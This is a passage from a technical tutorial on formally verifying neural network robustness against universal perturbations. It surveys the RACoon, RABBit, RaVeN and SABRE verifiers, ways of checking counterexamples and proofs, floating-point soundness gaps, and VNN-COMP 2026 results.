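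Take n images, and let gi(δ) be a margin that is non-negative exactly when the network still classifies image i correctly after the attacker adds δ. The property "no δ in the ball fools all n images" then reads:

for every δ in the ball, g1(δ) ≥ 0 or g2(δ) ≥ 0 or … or gn(δ) ≥ 0.

This is the usual "or" property, where the input δ ranges over a ball centred on zero. The network is n copies of the classifier side by side, and copy i receives image i plus δ.

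The running example fits this description. Suppose a classifier has two inputs, u and v, and its margin for the right class is

h(u, v) = 1 − 4·ReLU(u) + 8·ReLU(u − 2) − 4·ReLU(u − 4) − v.

Suppose the same perturbation (x1, x2) is added to two images, one at (0, 0) and one at (4, 0). For radii up to 2, the margin of the first image is 1 − 4·ReLU(x1) − x2, which is g1, and that of the second is 1 − 4·ReLU(−x1) − x2, which is g2. The margin h has a trough between the two images, so raising x1 moves the first image into the trough and lowering x1 moves the second one in. For any radius above 0.2, an attacker can cause either image to be misclassified, but up to a radius of 1 no single perturbation causes both to be misclassified.

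A verifier that checks the images separately therefore fails even if it is complete, because both counterexamples are real. To succeed, a verifier must use the fact that the two runs share δ.

In practice, people usually want to know how many images a single perturbation can make the network misclassify. The worst-case accuracy over a set of images is the smallest share that the network classifies correctly when any one δ in the ball is applied to all of them. In the running example, it is 50% for radii above 0.2 and up to 1. A verifier computes a certified accuracy, which is a proven lower bound on the worst-case accuracy.

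A limit on how many inputs one perturbation can fool is an "and" of many "or" properties. For example, "at most four of 20 images can be fooled at once" means that in every group of five images, at least one is not fooled. There are 15,504 such groups, so verifiers do not check them one by one.

### Linking the inputs, or every layer

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, combined linear bounds with a mixed-integer program. Their method computes linear lower bounds for each image separately, then puts them all into one program with a shared δ. For the running example at a radius of 0.3, the program is:

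```
minimise z1 + z2 subject to
  0.4 - 2*x1 - x2 <= o1
  0.4 + 2*x1 - x2 <= o2
  z1 = 1 if o1 >= 0, otherwise 0
  z2 = 1 if o2 >= 0, otherwise 0
  -0.3 <= x1 <= 0.3,  -0.3 <= x2 <= 0.3
```

The solver looks for a perturbation that makes as many z's as possible equal to 0. Both can be 0 only if both linear bounds are negative, which requires x2 > 0.4. The minimum is therefore 1, and the certified accuracy is 50%, compared with 0% if the images are checked separately.

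The method links the runs only through their inputs. It fixes each image's slopes before the program starts, independently of the other images, which can prevent the cancellation described earlier.

Zeng and colleagues also showed how to extend the result from a random batch of images to the whole population the batch was drawn from. The correction is large for small batches. When Banerjee and Singh applied it to batches of 20 images, it lowered the certified accuracy by 27.5 percentage points, so 54% on the batch became 26.5% for the population.

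RaVeN, a verifier that Banerjee, Xu and Singh published in 2024, links the runs at every layer by bounding the differences between them. Under a universal perturbation, two inputs always differ by the same amount as the original images, whatever δ is. This difference passes exactly through each linear layer, but the ReLUs require a relaxation, which *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* explains. Suppose that a neuron has input p in one run and q in the other, and that d = p − q lies between l < 0 and u > 0. Then

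l·(u − d)/(u − l) ≤ ReLU(p) − ReLU(q) ≤ u·(d − l)/(u − l).

RaVeN tightens these bounds when it has more information about the two runs. For instance, if p and q are both negative, both neurons output 0, so the difference is 0. The method adds constraints at every layer, so it becomes slow as the number of images grows.

### RACoon: tuning the slopes for a group of images

RACoon is the verifier in which Banerjee and Singh implemented the joint search for weights and slopes described earlier, based on the dual formula G(λ). Tuning the bounds for every possible group of images would take too long, since 20 images have more than a million subsets. RACoon therefore works in four steps:

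1. It checks each image separately and sets aside those it can prove robust. These images survive every δ in the ball, so removing them does not weaken the result.
2. It ranks the remaining images by the lower bounds on their margins and keeps the six that came closest to a proof.
3. For every group of up to four of these six images, it tunes the slopes and weights together in 20 gradient steps. There are 56 such groups.
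4. It puts the new linear bounds and the original ones into a mixed-integer program like the one above, which minimises the number of correctly classified images.

One image can belong to many groups, and each group gives it another set of linear bounds. All of these bounds hold, so the program can use whichever is highest at a given δ. The program also keeps the original bounds, so the certified accuracy is never lower than what the method of Zeng and colleagues gives from the same starting bounds.

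Each disjunct is a conjunction of nine conditions, because the correct class must beat all nine others. A group of four digits therefore expands into 9^4 = 6,561 clauses. RACoon tunes the slopes for only one of these clauses and leaves the rest to the final program, which has about 200 binary variables for 20 images and ten classes.

### What joint tuning gains

The four comparisons mentioned earlier, in which only joint tuning succeeded, used pairs of images on small networks, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10. On one of the MNIST networks, with a radius of 0.12, Banerjee and Singh got a best bound of −0.2 from separate tuning. A linear program over the two separately tuned bounds raised it only to −0.05.

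The main experiment used ten sets of random images for each network, with 20 images per set for MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-10. The table shows average certified accuracies for six of the 14 combinations of network and radius. COLT, IBP and DiffAI are training methods that make networks easier to certify.

| Network and training | Radius | Images checked separately | Only inputs linked | RACoon | RACoon's time |
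|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small, standard | 0.08 | 38.5% | 48.0% | 54.0% | 5.2 s |
| MNIST, small, COLT | 0.15 | 69.0% | 69.0% | 85.5% | 2.7 s |
| MNIST, large, DiffAI | 0.20 | 81.5% | 81.5% | 91.5% | 7.6 s |
| CIFAR-10, small, standard | 1/255 | 52.0% | 55.0% | 58.0% | 7.2 s |
| CIFAR-10, small, IBP | 6/255 | 17.0% | 17.0% | 39.0% | 6.8 s |
| CIFAR-10, large, DiffAI | 3/255 | 17.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% | 11.9 s |

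The largest gains over linking only the inputs were 16.5 percentage points on MNIST and 22 on CIFAR-10. (The paper writes them with a percent sign, but they are differences between two percentages.)

Part of this gain comes simply from tuning the slopes, which the older method does not do. On the CIFAR-10 network with the 22-point gain, tuning the slopes separately for each image raises the certified accuracy from 17% to 29%, and joint tuning adds the other 10 points. A fairer baseline uses separately tuned bounds in the same mixed-integer program. RACoon improves on this baseline by 0 to 13 points, with an average of just under 5 over the 14 cases.

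The size of the groups matters less than the number of images considered. On the MNIST network with standard training, at a radius of 0.1, RACoon certified 26.5% when it jointly tuned only the two most promising images. Using all pairs from the seven most promising images raised this to 34.5%. Allowing groups of up to four gave no further improvement and increased the time from 5.1 to 8.2 seconds. On another MNIST network, larger groups added one percentage point.

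RACoon is slower than linking only the inputs on these small sets, but it can be faster on larger ones. With 25 CIFAR-10 images and a network with standard training, RACoon took 19 seconds and the older method took 92. The older method keeps images in its mixed-integer program even when they are already proved robust, which makes the program harder to solve.

Adding more images can also reduce RACoon's gain, because it still selects only six for joint tuning. On the MNIST network with standard training, its lead over the older method fell from 6 percentage points with 20 images to 1 point with 50, but on the network trained with COLT, the lead hardly changed.

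The same program can bound the errors in a string of digits. Suppose a network reads a string of 20 handwritten zeros and ones, and one perturbation affects every digit. The number of misread digits is the Hamming distance between the true string and the network's reading. For one network at a radius of 0.3, a method that linked only the inputs proved that at most 11 digits could be wrong on average. RACoon lowered this limit to 3.

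### RABBit: splitting several runs

RACoon bounds the whole ball at once, so the limits of constant weights apply to it. In the running example, it cannot prove the pair safe for radii above 1/3. *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit* (Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, 2024) added branch and bound in two ways.

Strong bounding splits neurons in every copy of the network and bounds each resulting case jointly across the copies. Each case has its own weights λ, slopes α and multipliers β for the split neurons, and gradient ascent tunes them together. If the bound is non-negative in every case, no allowed perturbation makes the network misclassify every input in the group. In the running example, this is the neuron splitting shown in the previous section, with one unstable neuron per image.

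The disadvantage of joint splitting is that the cases multiply across images. Suppose the verifier has time for 4,096 cases and the group has four images. If it splits three neurons per image, each image has 8 cases, which combine into 8^4 = 4,096 joint cases. If it split each image separately, each could have 1,024 cases, enough to split ten neurons. In general, if the verifier has time for m cases and the group has n images, each image gets the n-th root of m cases under joint splitting and m/n under separate splitting.

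Strong bounding also gives only a yes-or-no result for each group. Its cases have different linear bounds, and there are too many of them to include in the final mixed-integer program.

Strong branching splits each image separately but keeps one linear lower bound on the margin for the whole ball. It takes the coefficients L from RACoon's joint tuning and uses branch and bound to find the largest constant b for which L·δ + b never exceeds the margin. This b is the minimum of the margin minus L·δ. Any lower bound on that minimum is also a valid constant, so the search can stop early. Splitting therefore improves the bound without enlarging the final program, and L remains suitable for combining the image with others.

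This method cannot help in the running example. For the first image, L is (−2, −1), and the difference g1 + 2·x1 + x2 equals 1 − 2·|x1|. At a radius of 0.45 its minimum is 0.1, the same constant that the chord already gives. Other coefficients would not help either, because no linear bounds on the whole square can give a joint result better than −0.35. Strong branching is useful when the bounds lie well below the margins, as they often do in deeper networks.

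RABBit combines the two methods. It runs RACoon first, then strong branching on the most promising images, and spends the remaining time on strong bounding for one group after another. Whenever it proves that no perturbation fools all the images in a group, it adds the constraint that at least one of their z's equals 1. These constraints can reinforce each other. With three images, proofs for all three pairs give

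z1 + z2 ≥ 1,   z1 + z3 ≥ 1,   z2 + z3 ≥ 1,

so at least two of the three images survive any perturbation. RABBit solves the mixed-integer program again after each new proof and keeps the best result, so it has a valid certified accuracy whenever it stops.

### Results with 50 images

Suresh and colleagues tested nine combinations of network and radius, each on ten sets of 50 images, with a limit of 50 minutes per set. The table shows six of these combinations. The column for separate splitting gives the best result among α,β-CROWN and two other branch-and-bound verifiers, which all handle each image on its own.

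| Network and training | Radius | RACoon | Separate splitting | Strong bounding | Strong branching | RABBit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small, standard | 1/255 | 45.4% | 62.2% | 63.8% | 63.2% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10, small, DiffAI | 5/255 | 51.6% | 55.0% | 59.0% | 59.0% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-10, large, DiffAI | 2/255 | 54.8% | 61.6% | 62.8% | 62.6% | 63.0% |
| MNIST, small, standard | 0.07 | 60.6% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 84.8% |
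| MNIST, small, SABR | 0.15 | 45.8% | 60.2% | 62.6% | 62.2% | 63.4% |
| MNIST, small, CITRUS | 0.15 | 44.6% | 73.0% | 74.0% | 73.4% | 74.6% |

In all nine cases, α,β-CROWN certified more than RACoon, although it ignores the fact that the images share one perturbation. On the last network in the table, the difference was 28 percentage points. Many of the images that RACoon could not certify were robust individually, and splitting was enough to prove it. However, RACoon needs only seconds, whereas α,β-CROWN had up to 50 minutes.

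RABBit's gain over the best separate verifier ranges from 0.6 to 4.8 percentage points, or 0.3 to 2.4 more images out of 50. This is much smaller than the gains in the RACoon paper because the baseline is stronger. On three CIFAR-10 networks, RABBit was ahead of α,β-CROWN throughout the run, so its gain there does not depend on the time limit. Strong bounding and strong branching were within one point of each other in every case, and combining them always gave the best result.

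The comparison with RaVeN used sets of five images because RaVeN is slow on larger sets. RaVeN certified up to 3 points more than RACoon, and RABBit certified 3 to 16 points more than RaVeN. The comparison did not include verifiers that split each image separately, so it is unclear how much of RABBit's lead comes from linking the runs.

The results exclude images that the network misclassifies without perturbation, which makes the CIFAR-10 figures look better than they are. The small network trained with DiffAI classifies only 45.9% of unperturbed images correctly, so the 59.8% of those that are certified make up about 27% of all images.

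Networks can also be trained directly against universal perturbations. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) argues that training against separate perturbations for each image reduces accuracy unnecessarily, and proposes the method that produced the CITRUS networks. In RABBit's tests on MNIST at a radius of 0.15, the CITRUS network reached a certified accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 63.4% for a network trained with SABR, which uses separate perturbations. The CITRUS network was also slightly more accurate on unperturbed images. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, the certified accuracies were nearly equal, at 83.6% for CITRUS and 84.0% for SABR.

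### Splitting on the difference between runs

RABBit splits on whether a neuron is active in one run. SABRE, the verifier in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, instead compares a neuron's inputs in two runs, p and q, and splits on which is larger. Knowing the sign of p − q tightens the bounds on ReLU(p) − ReLU(q) in RaVeN's relaxation, but it doesn't make the ReLUs linear. If p ≥ q, the difference between the outputs can still be anything from 0 to p − q, so SABRE may fail to prove a true property even after splitting every neuron.

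SABRE was built for global robustness, which requires that any two nearby inputs in a region give outputs that differ by at most a fixed amount. This property links two runs but involves no "or", because the difference only has to stay between a lower and an upper limit. The paper compares SABRE with two methods that split neurons in individual runs, as RABBit does. All three start with RaVeN and split only if it fails.

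| Benchmark | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by splitting individual runs (better method) | Added by SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 12 | 67 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 27 | 54 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 8 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 31 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 24 | 33 |

SABRE solved more problems on every benchmark except CIFAR-10, where the result depended on the distance allowed between the two inputs. When they could be at most 1/256 apart, SABRE added 5 proofs and splitting individual runs added 16. At 3/256, SABRE added 8 and splitting added 4.

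These results may not carry over to universal perturbations. In global robustness, the difference between the two inputs can vary in sign, so a verifier can split on differences from the first hidden layer onwards. Under a universal perturbation, the difference between two images is fixed, and so is the difference between the inputs of any neuron in the first hidden layer, so splitting on differences could only help in later layers. The paper did not test this. It describes RABBit as the only earlier relational verifier with branch and bound known to its authors.

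### Limits of scale

The largest networks in the RACoon and RABBit experiments have seven layers and 2.5 million parameters. Both papers state that their methods do not scale to networks trained on very large datasets such as ImageNet. Batches are also limited to at most 50 images, which matters for guarantees about a whole population because the statistical correction shrinks only as the batch grows.

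Neither verifier is complete. RABBit draws its groups from only the 10 most promising images for CIFAR-10 and the 24 most promising for MNIST, and it may run out of time before trying them all. An exact mixed-integer program would be complete in principle. But for 50 copies of a network with 5,000 ReLUs, it could need up to 250,000 binary variables, and the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with that number.

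## Checking the verdict and judging the tools

A verifier returns "violated", "proved" or "unknown". "Violated" is the easiest verdict to check because it comes with an input that anyone can run through the network. "Proved" rests on a long computation that nobody can repeat by hand. "Unknown" leaves the property undecided, but two values may still help. The user should ask for the verifier's lower bound on the min-max value and the lowest value of the largest margin that its attack found. If the attack's value is well above zero, the bound is probably just loose.

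### Checking a counterexample

A counterexample can be checked by running the reported input through the network as deployed, with the same preprocessing and number format. It is valid if every coordinate lies within ε of the reference input and every margin is negative.

Rounding can push an input out of the ball. The 32-bit floating-point number closest to 0.3 is about 0.30000001, so the corner (0.3, 0.3), stored in that format, lies just outside the ball of radius 0.3. A tool that reports a corner should round its coordinates inwards.

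The VNN-COMP organisers used to allow a small tolerance on all the constraints. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that this changes the problem, so two tools with opposite answers could both count as correct. In the running example with a radius of exactly 1, the property is true, but a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs would admit the point (0, 1.0001), where both margins are −0.0001.

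In 2026 the input therefore had to satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers recomputed the outputs with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for running ONNX models. If the outputs missed the query's constraints by at most 0.0001, the tool still got full points, but the organisers did not use that counterexample to penalise another tool's proof. With a radius of 0.99995, for example, both margins are 0.00005 at the input (0, 0.99995). A tool that reported this input as a violation would get full points even though the property is true. Such an input only shows the user that the min-max value is close to zero.

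Checking a counterexample requires rerunning the network on its input, because the outputs that a tool reports can be wrong. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexample files lacked the outputs or gave values that differed from ONNX Runtime's, so they used only the inputs. In 2026, a late bug in a new tool called Agate corrupted its counterexamples. The tool received 955 penalties and no credit for any violation.

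### What can be wrong with a proof

A proof shows that the query, as the tool read it, has no solution in the arithmetic that the tool assumed. Several things can therefore go wrong:

- The file states the property backwards, or joins its conditions with the wrong connective.
- The query treats ties differently from the deployed system.
- The tool's parser misreads a nested formula or a strict inequality.
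- The tool reasons about real numbers, but the network runs in floating-point arithmetic.
- The tool has a bug.

Tests with known answers catch some of these errors. A tool should prove the property in the running example at a radius of 0.45 and report a violation at 1.01. If it reports a violation at 0.45, it may have dropped one disjunct or required both. If it reports a proof at 1.01, it is unsound or the file is wrong. Users can also test their own network by enlarging the ball until it contains an input known to violate the property, at which point the verdict must change.

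A tool's parser is worth testing separately, because developers had to write their own parsers for VNN-LIB 1.0. In 2026 every benchmark in the competition's main track also came in version 2.0, but tools fell back to 1.0 when they did not support a construct. Agate's parser could not handle strict inequalities. Roy and colleagues recommend recording the VNN-LIB and ONNX versions, since the meaning of a query depends on both. The ONNX version has to come from the model file, because the query file does not include it.

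### Real numbers and deployed networks

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network computed in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for the outputs the deployed network produces. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness.

The result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. In 64-bit arithmetic that rounds down, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, whereas 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next, so the same input can have several possible outputs. The result also depends on the precision, since 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit.

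Many verifiers round their bounds outwards so that the bounds enclose the exact result despite the verifier's own rounding errors. According to Szász and colleagues, the bounds are guaranteed to enclose the deployed network's result only if an order of operations that produces the extreme value is known. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not help, because the deployed network still rounds.

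To show that the gap matters, Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the order or precision of the arithmetic, so they can work correctly in exact arithmetic but fail on particular hardware. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. These networks are deliberate attacks, so the result matters most to someone who receives a network from an untrusted source.

For an ordinary network, a large min-max value gives some reassurance about rounding errors. In the running example, the network adds 2 to x2 and later subtracts it. In 32-bit arithmetic this changes x2 by at most about 0.00000012, which is negligible next to a min-max value of 0.55. If the constant were 2^24 instead, y0 would still equal x2 in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the addition would lose x2 completely, and y0 would be 0 throughout the square of radius 0.45. Very large intermediate values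 are therefore a warning sign even when the proved margin is large.

### Planted counterexamples

A false proof is usually discovered only when somebody finds a counterexample. In VNN-COMP 2023, the verifier Marabou reported a proof for every query in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no other tool found a violation. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

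Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, recount this case and propose to remedy it with networks that contain deliberately planted counterexamples. For each chosen input, they pick a random perturbation inside the ball and a wrong class, then train the network with two objectives. The first makes the network predict the wrong class at the planted point, but only by a small margin, because a large one would help an attack find the point. The second trains the network to resist attacks elsewhere in the ball.

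These objectives conflict, and training on a new attack in each round tended to undo earlier progress. The method therefore keeps the perturbations from several recent rounds and trains on all of them. It then searches each ball with a stronger attack and discards every case where the attack succeeds. It also includes ordinary inputs without planted counterexamples, so that a developer cannot assume every property is false.

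The benchmark contains 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples, and it exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. It tests ordinary robustness, so it does not show whether a tool combines the disjuncts of an "or" property correctly. To test that, a hidden counterexample would have to make every disjunct's margin negative at the same input.

Another check takes less computation and works even when the property is true. Developers of the ACT verifier run sample inputs through the network and compare the resulting values with the bounds the tool computed for the same region. If any value falls outside its bounds, the tool has a bug. Random samples can miss a small error, but the check covers every neuron, not just the final verdict.

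### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also output a proof that a much simpler program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes such proofs for a verifier that splits neurons and solves linear programs. The proof is a tree with the same case splits as the search, and each leaf lists multipliers for the linear constraints. The checker multiplies the constraints by these numbers, adds them up and confirms that the result is impossible. The Farkas lemma, a standard theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the constraints have no solution.

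The running example at a radius of 0.45 needs three leaves. The query requires g1 ≤ 0 and g2 ≤ 0, using non-strict inequalities.

| Case | Constraints to combine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron inactive | g1 = 1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x2 ≥ 1, but x2 ≤ 0.45 |
| First active, second inactive | g2 = 1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x2 ≥ 1, but x2 ≤ 0.45 |
| Both active | half of g1 = 1 − 4·x1 − x2 ≤ 0 plus half of g2 = 1 + 4·x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x2 ≥ 1, but x2 ≤ 0.45 |

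The checker has to confirm that the three cases cover everything and that the sums are right. In the last case, the multipliers of the two output constraints are the weights λ, both equal to one half. So for an "or" property, the proof records which disjuncts the verifier combined and with what weights.

Real proofs are much larger, mainly because the verifier deduces tighter limits for many neurons. Each deduction is a lemma with its own list of multipliers, and the verifier stores it whether or not it is useful. Isac and colleagues remove the useless ones. When the verifier closes a leaf, their method checks the coefficient of each variable in the combined constraint. The proof uses only the upper limit if the coefficient is positive, only the lower limit if it is negative, and neither if it is zero. The method keeps the lemmas that supplied the necessary limits, then repeats the analysis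 on the proofs of those lemmas. In the first case above, the coefficient of the second neuron's output is zero, so the method can remove any lemma about that neuron.

A further step is to look for a smaller set of lemmas that still supports each conclusion. The best version of this method shrank proofs by 37% to 82% on average, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification itself took 7% to 20% longer. The method runs during the verifier's search, so the verifier can delete unused lemmas immediately and save memory.

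Such a proof removes the need to trust the verifier's search and its floating-point solver. It does not show that the query expresses the property the user intended, or that the deployed network matches the real-number model. Most tools also do not provide such proofs, and Ladner and colleagues mention requiring them only as a long-term goal for VNN-COMP. A bound-propagation tool could at least save the slopes, weights and multipliers for each case. Since any valid values give a sound bound, a second program could recompute the bounds from them without repeating the optimisation.

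### The competition's rules and overall results

Thirteen tools took part in VNN-COMP 2026, which concluded in Lisbon in July. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, and an extended track added six benchmarks with 245 queries. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scored zero. On each benchmark, the organisers scaled the scores so that the best tool got 100. α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 2,344 points out of 2,400. Vibecheck followed with 2,279, PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. The first three also led the extended track, in the same order.

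Vibecheck, a new tool, received no penalties. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The 2025 competition used the same point system on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third.

NeuralSAT placed lower in 2026 largely because of penalties. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, it solved 963 of 1,080 queries but received 86 penalties, which reduced its score there to zero. Without them, it would have finished ahead of PyRAT. The published count of wrong answers combines false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, so it does not show how often a tool wrongly reported a property as proved. False proofs matter much more to a user, who can detect a bad counterexample immediately by running the network on it.

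Many false proofs also go unpenalised, because a tool loses points for one only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. Even if every error were found, a tool that guessed would gain points overall as long as fewer than one in 16 of its answers were wrong. SobolBox, for example, samples and optimises inputs, then reports a proof if none of the outputs it has found violates the property. Its developer describes these verdicts as unsound, but the competition credited 204 of them, with full marks on two benchmarks, and penalised the tool only twice. Although SobolBox did not prove these properties, most are probably true, because sound tools proved many of the same ones.

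On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123, and no tool found a violation. Its designers had removed most queries with counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. ACT's result may be a real advance, but we can't tell from the score, and Marabou's perfect result in 2023 is a reason for caution. ACT's proofs account for 38.5 of the 56 points α,β-CROWN lost overall, though the tools would have ranked in the same order without them.

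### Results on "or" properties

Most of the benchmarks test ordinary robustness or limits on a single output, so the overall ranking says little about "or" properties. Four benchmarks in the regular track clearly contain them:

- **ACAS Xu.** Besides φ3 and φ4, property φ2 is an "or". It requires that clear of conflict never has the highest score, so at least one other advisory must score higher.
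- **SAT ReLU.** These networks encode 3-SAT problems with known answers. The safe property is "y1 < 1 or y2 > 0", where y1 reaches 1 if all clauses are satisfied and y2 is positive if some input is neither 0 nor 1.
- **LSNC-ReLU.** For a controller of a simulated drone, either the state lies outside a given ring or a stability condition holds.
- **YOLO.** At least one of an object detector's boxes must still identify the object correctly after the perturbation.

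SAT ReLU most directly tests whether a tool can handle the disjunction as a whole. With the clause formula from the NP-completeness proof, setting every input to 0.5 satisfies all the clauses, so the first disjunct fails at that point. The second fails wherever all inputs are 0 or 1. Neither disjunct holds on the whole box, so no sound tool can prove such a property by checking each one separately there.

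The table shows how many true properties eight of the tools proved. The ACAS Xu columns come from the published results for individual queries, which are listed in order of property. A zero can also mean that a tool did not enter the benchmark.

| Tool | Overall place | φ3 and φ4 (84 true) | φ2 (6 true) | SAT ReLU (50 true) | LSNC-ReLU (68 true) | YOLO (72 queries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
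| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 84 | 6 | 50 | 68 | 66 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 84 | 6 | 50 | 68 | 64 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 84 | 6 | 39 | 0 | 50 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 84 | 6 | 50 | 0 | 64 |
| NNV | 5 | 81 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CORA | 6 | 84 | 5 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| n2v | 8 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 54 | 0 | 31 | 0 | 8 |

The two top tools overall also lead on these benchmarks, but the order below them changes. NeuralSAT did better than PyRAT on SAT ReLU and YOLO. CORA proved all 50 true SAT ReLU properties, while NNV, which ranked one place higher overall, proved none. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any properties on LSNC-ReLU, where the time limit was about half a minute per query.

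The φ3 and φ4 queries are too easy to distinguish between the tools. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that attacks the network and then bounds it without splitting, proved 54 of them. If SuperSimple bounds each disjunct separately, then a single disjunct holds throughout the box in each of those 54 queries. Agate proved at least 81 using only interval arithmetic and input splitting. The few true φ2 queries are harder, and neither SuperSimple nor n2v proved any of them.

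SuperSimple's 31 proofs on SAT ReLU are suspicious because the tool does not split and received 14 penalties on the same benchmark. The results do not show whether these penalties were for false proofs or bad counterexamples.

Tools have clearly improved on violated properties. Reluplex timed out on φ7 in 2017. In 2026 six tools found a counterexample to it, and α,β-CROWN took 0.37 seconds.

These results still favour the winner somewhat. The α,β-CROWN team proposed both LSNC-ReLU and YOLO, and developers may tune their tools for each benchmark. For a new "or" property, it is safer to run two tools with different methods, such as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, and to investigate any disagreement.

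### What to report with a certificate

A report of a certificate should state:

- the exact network file, its ONNX version and any preprocessing of the inputs;
- the safe property in words, the query file, its VNN-LIB version and the treatment of ties;
- the reference input and the radius, in the units that the network receives;
- the tool's version, settings, time limit and hardware;
- the arithmetic that the tool assumed, and the number format, software and hardware of the deployed network;
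- for "proved", the lower bound on the min-max value, any checkable proof and the results of tests with known answers;
- for "violated", the input at full precision and every margin recomputed on the deployed network;
- for "unknown", the best lower bound and the lowest value of the largest margin that an attack found.
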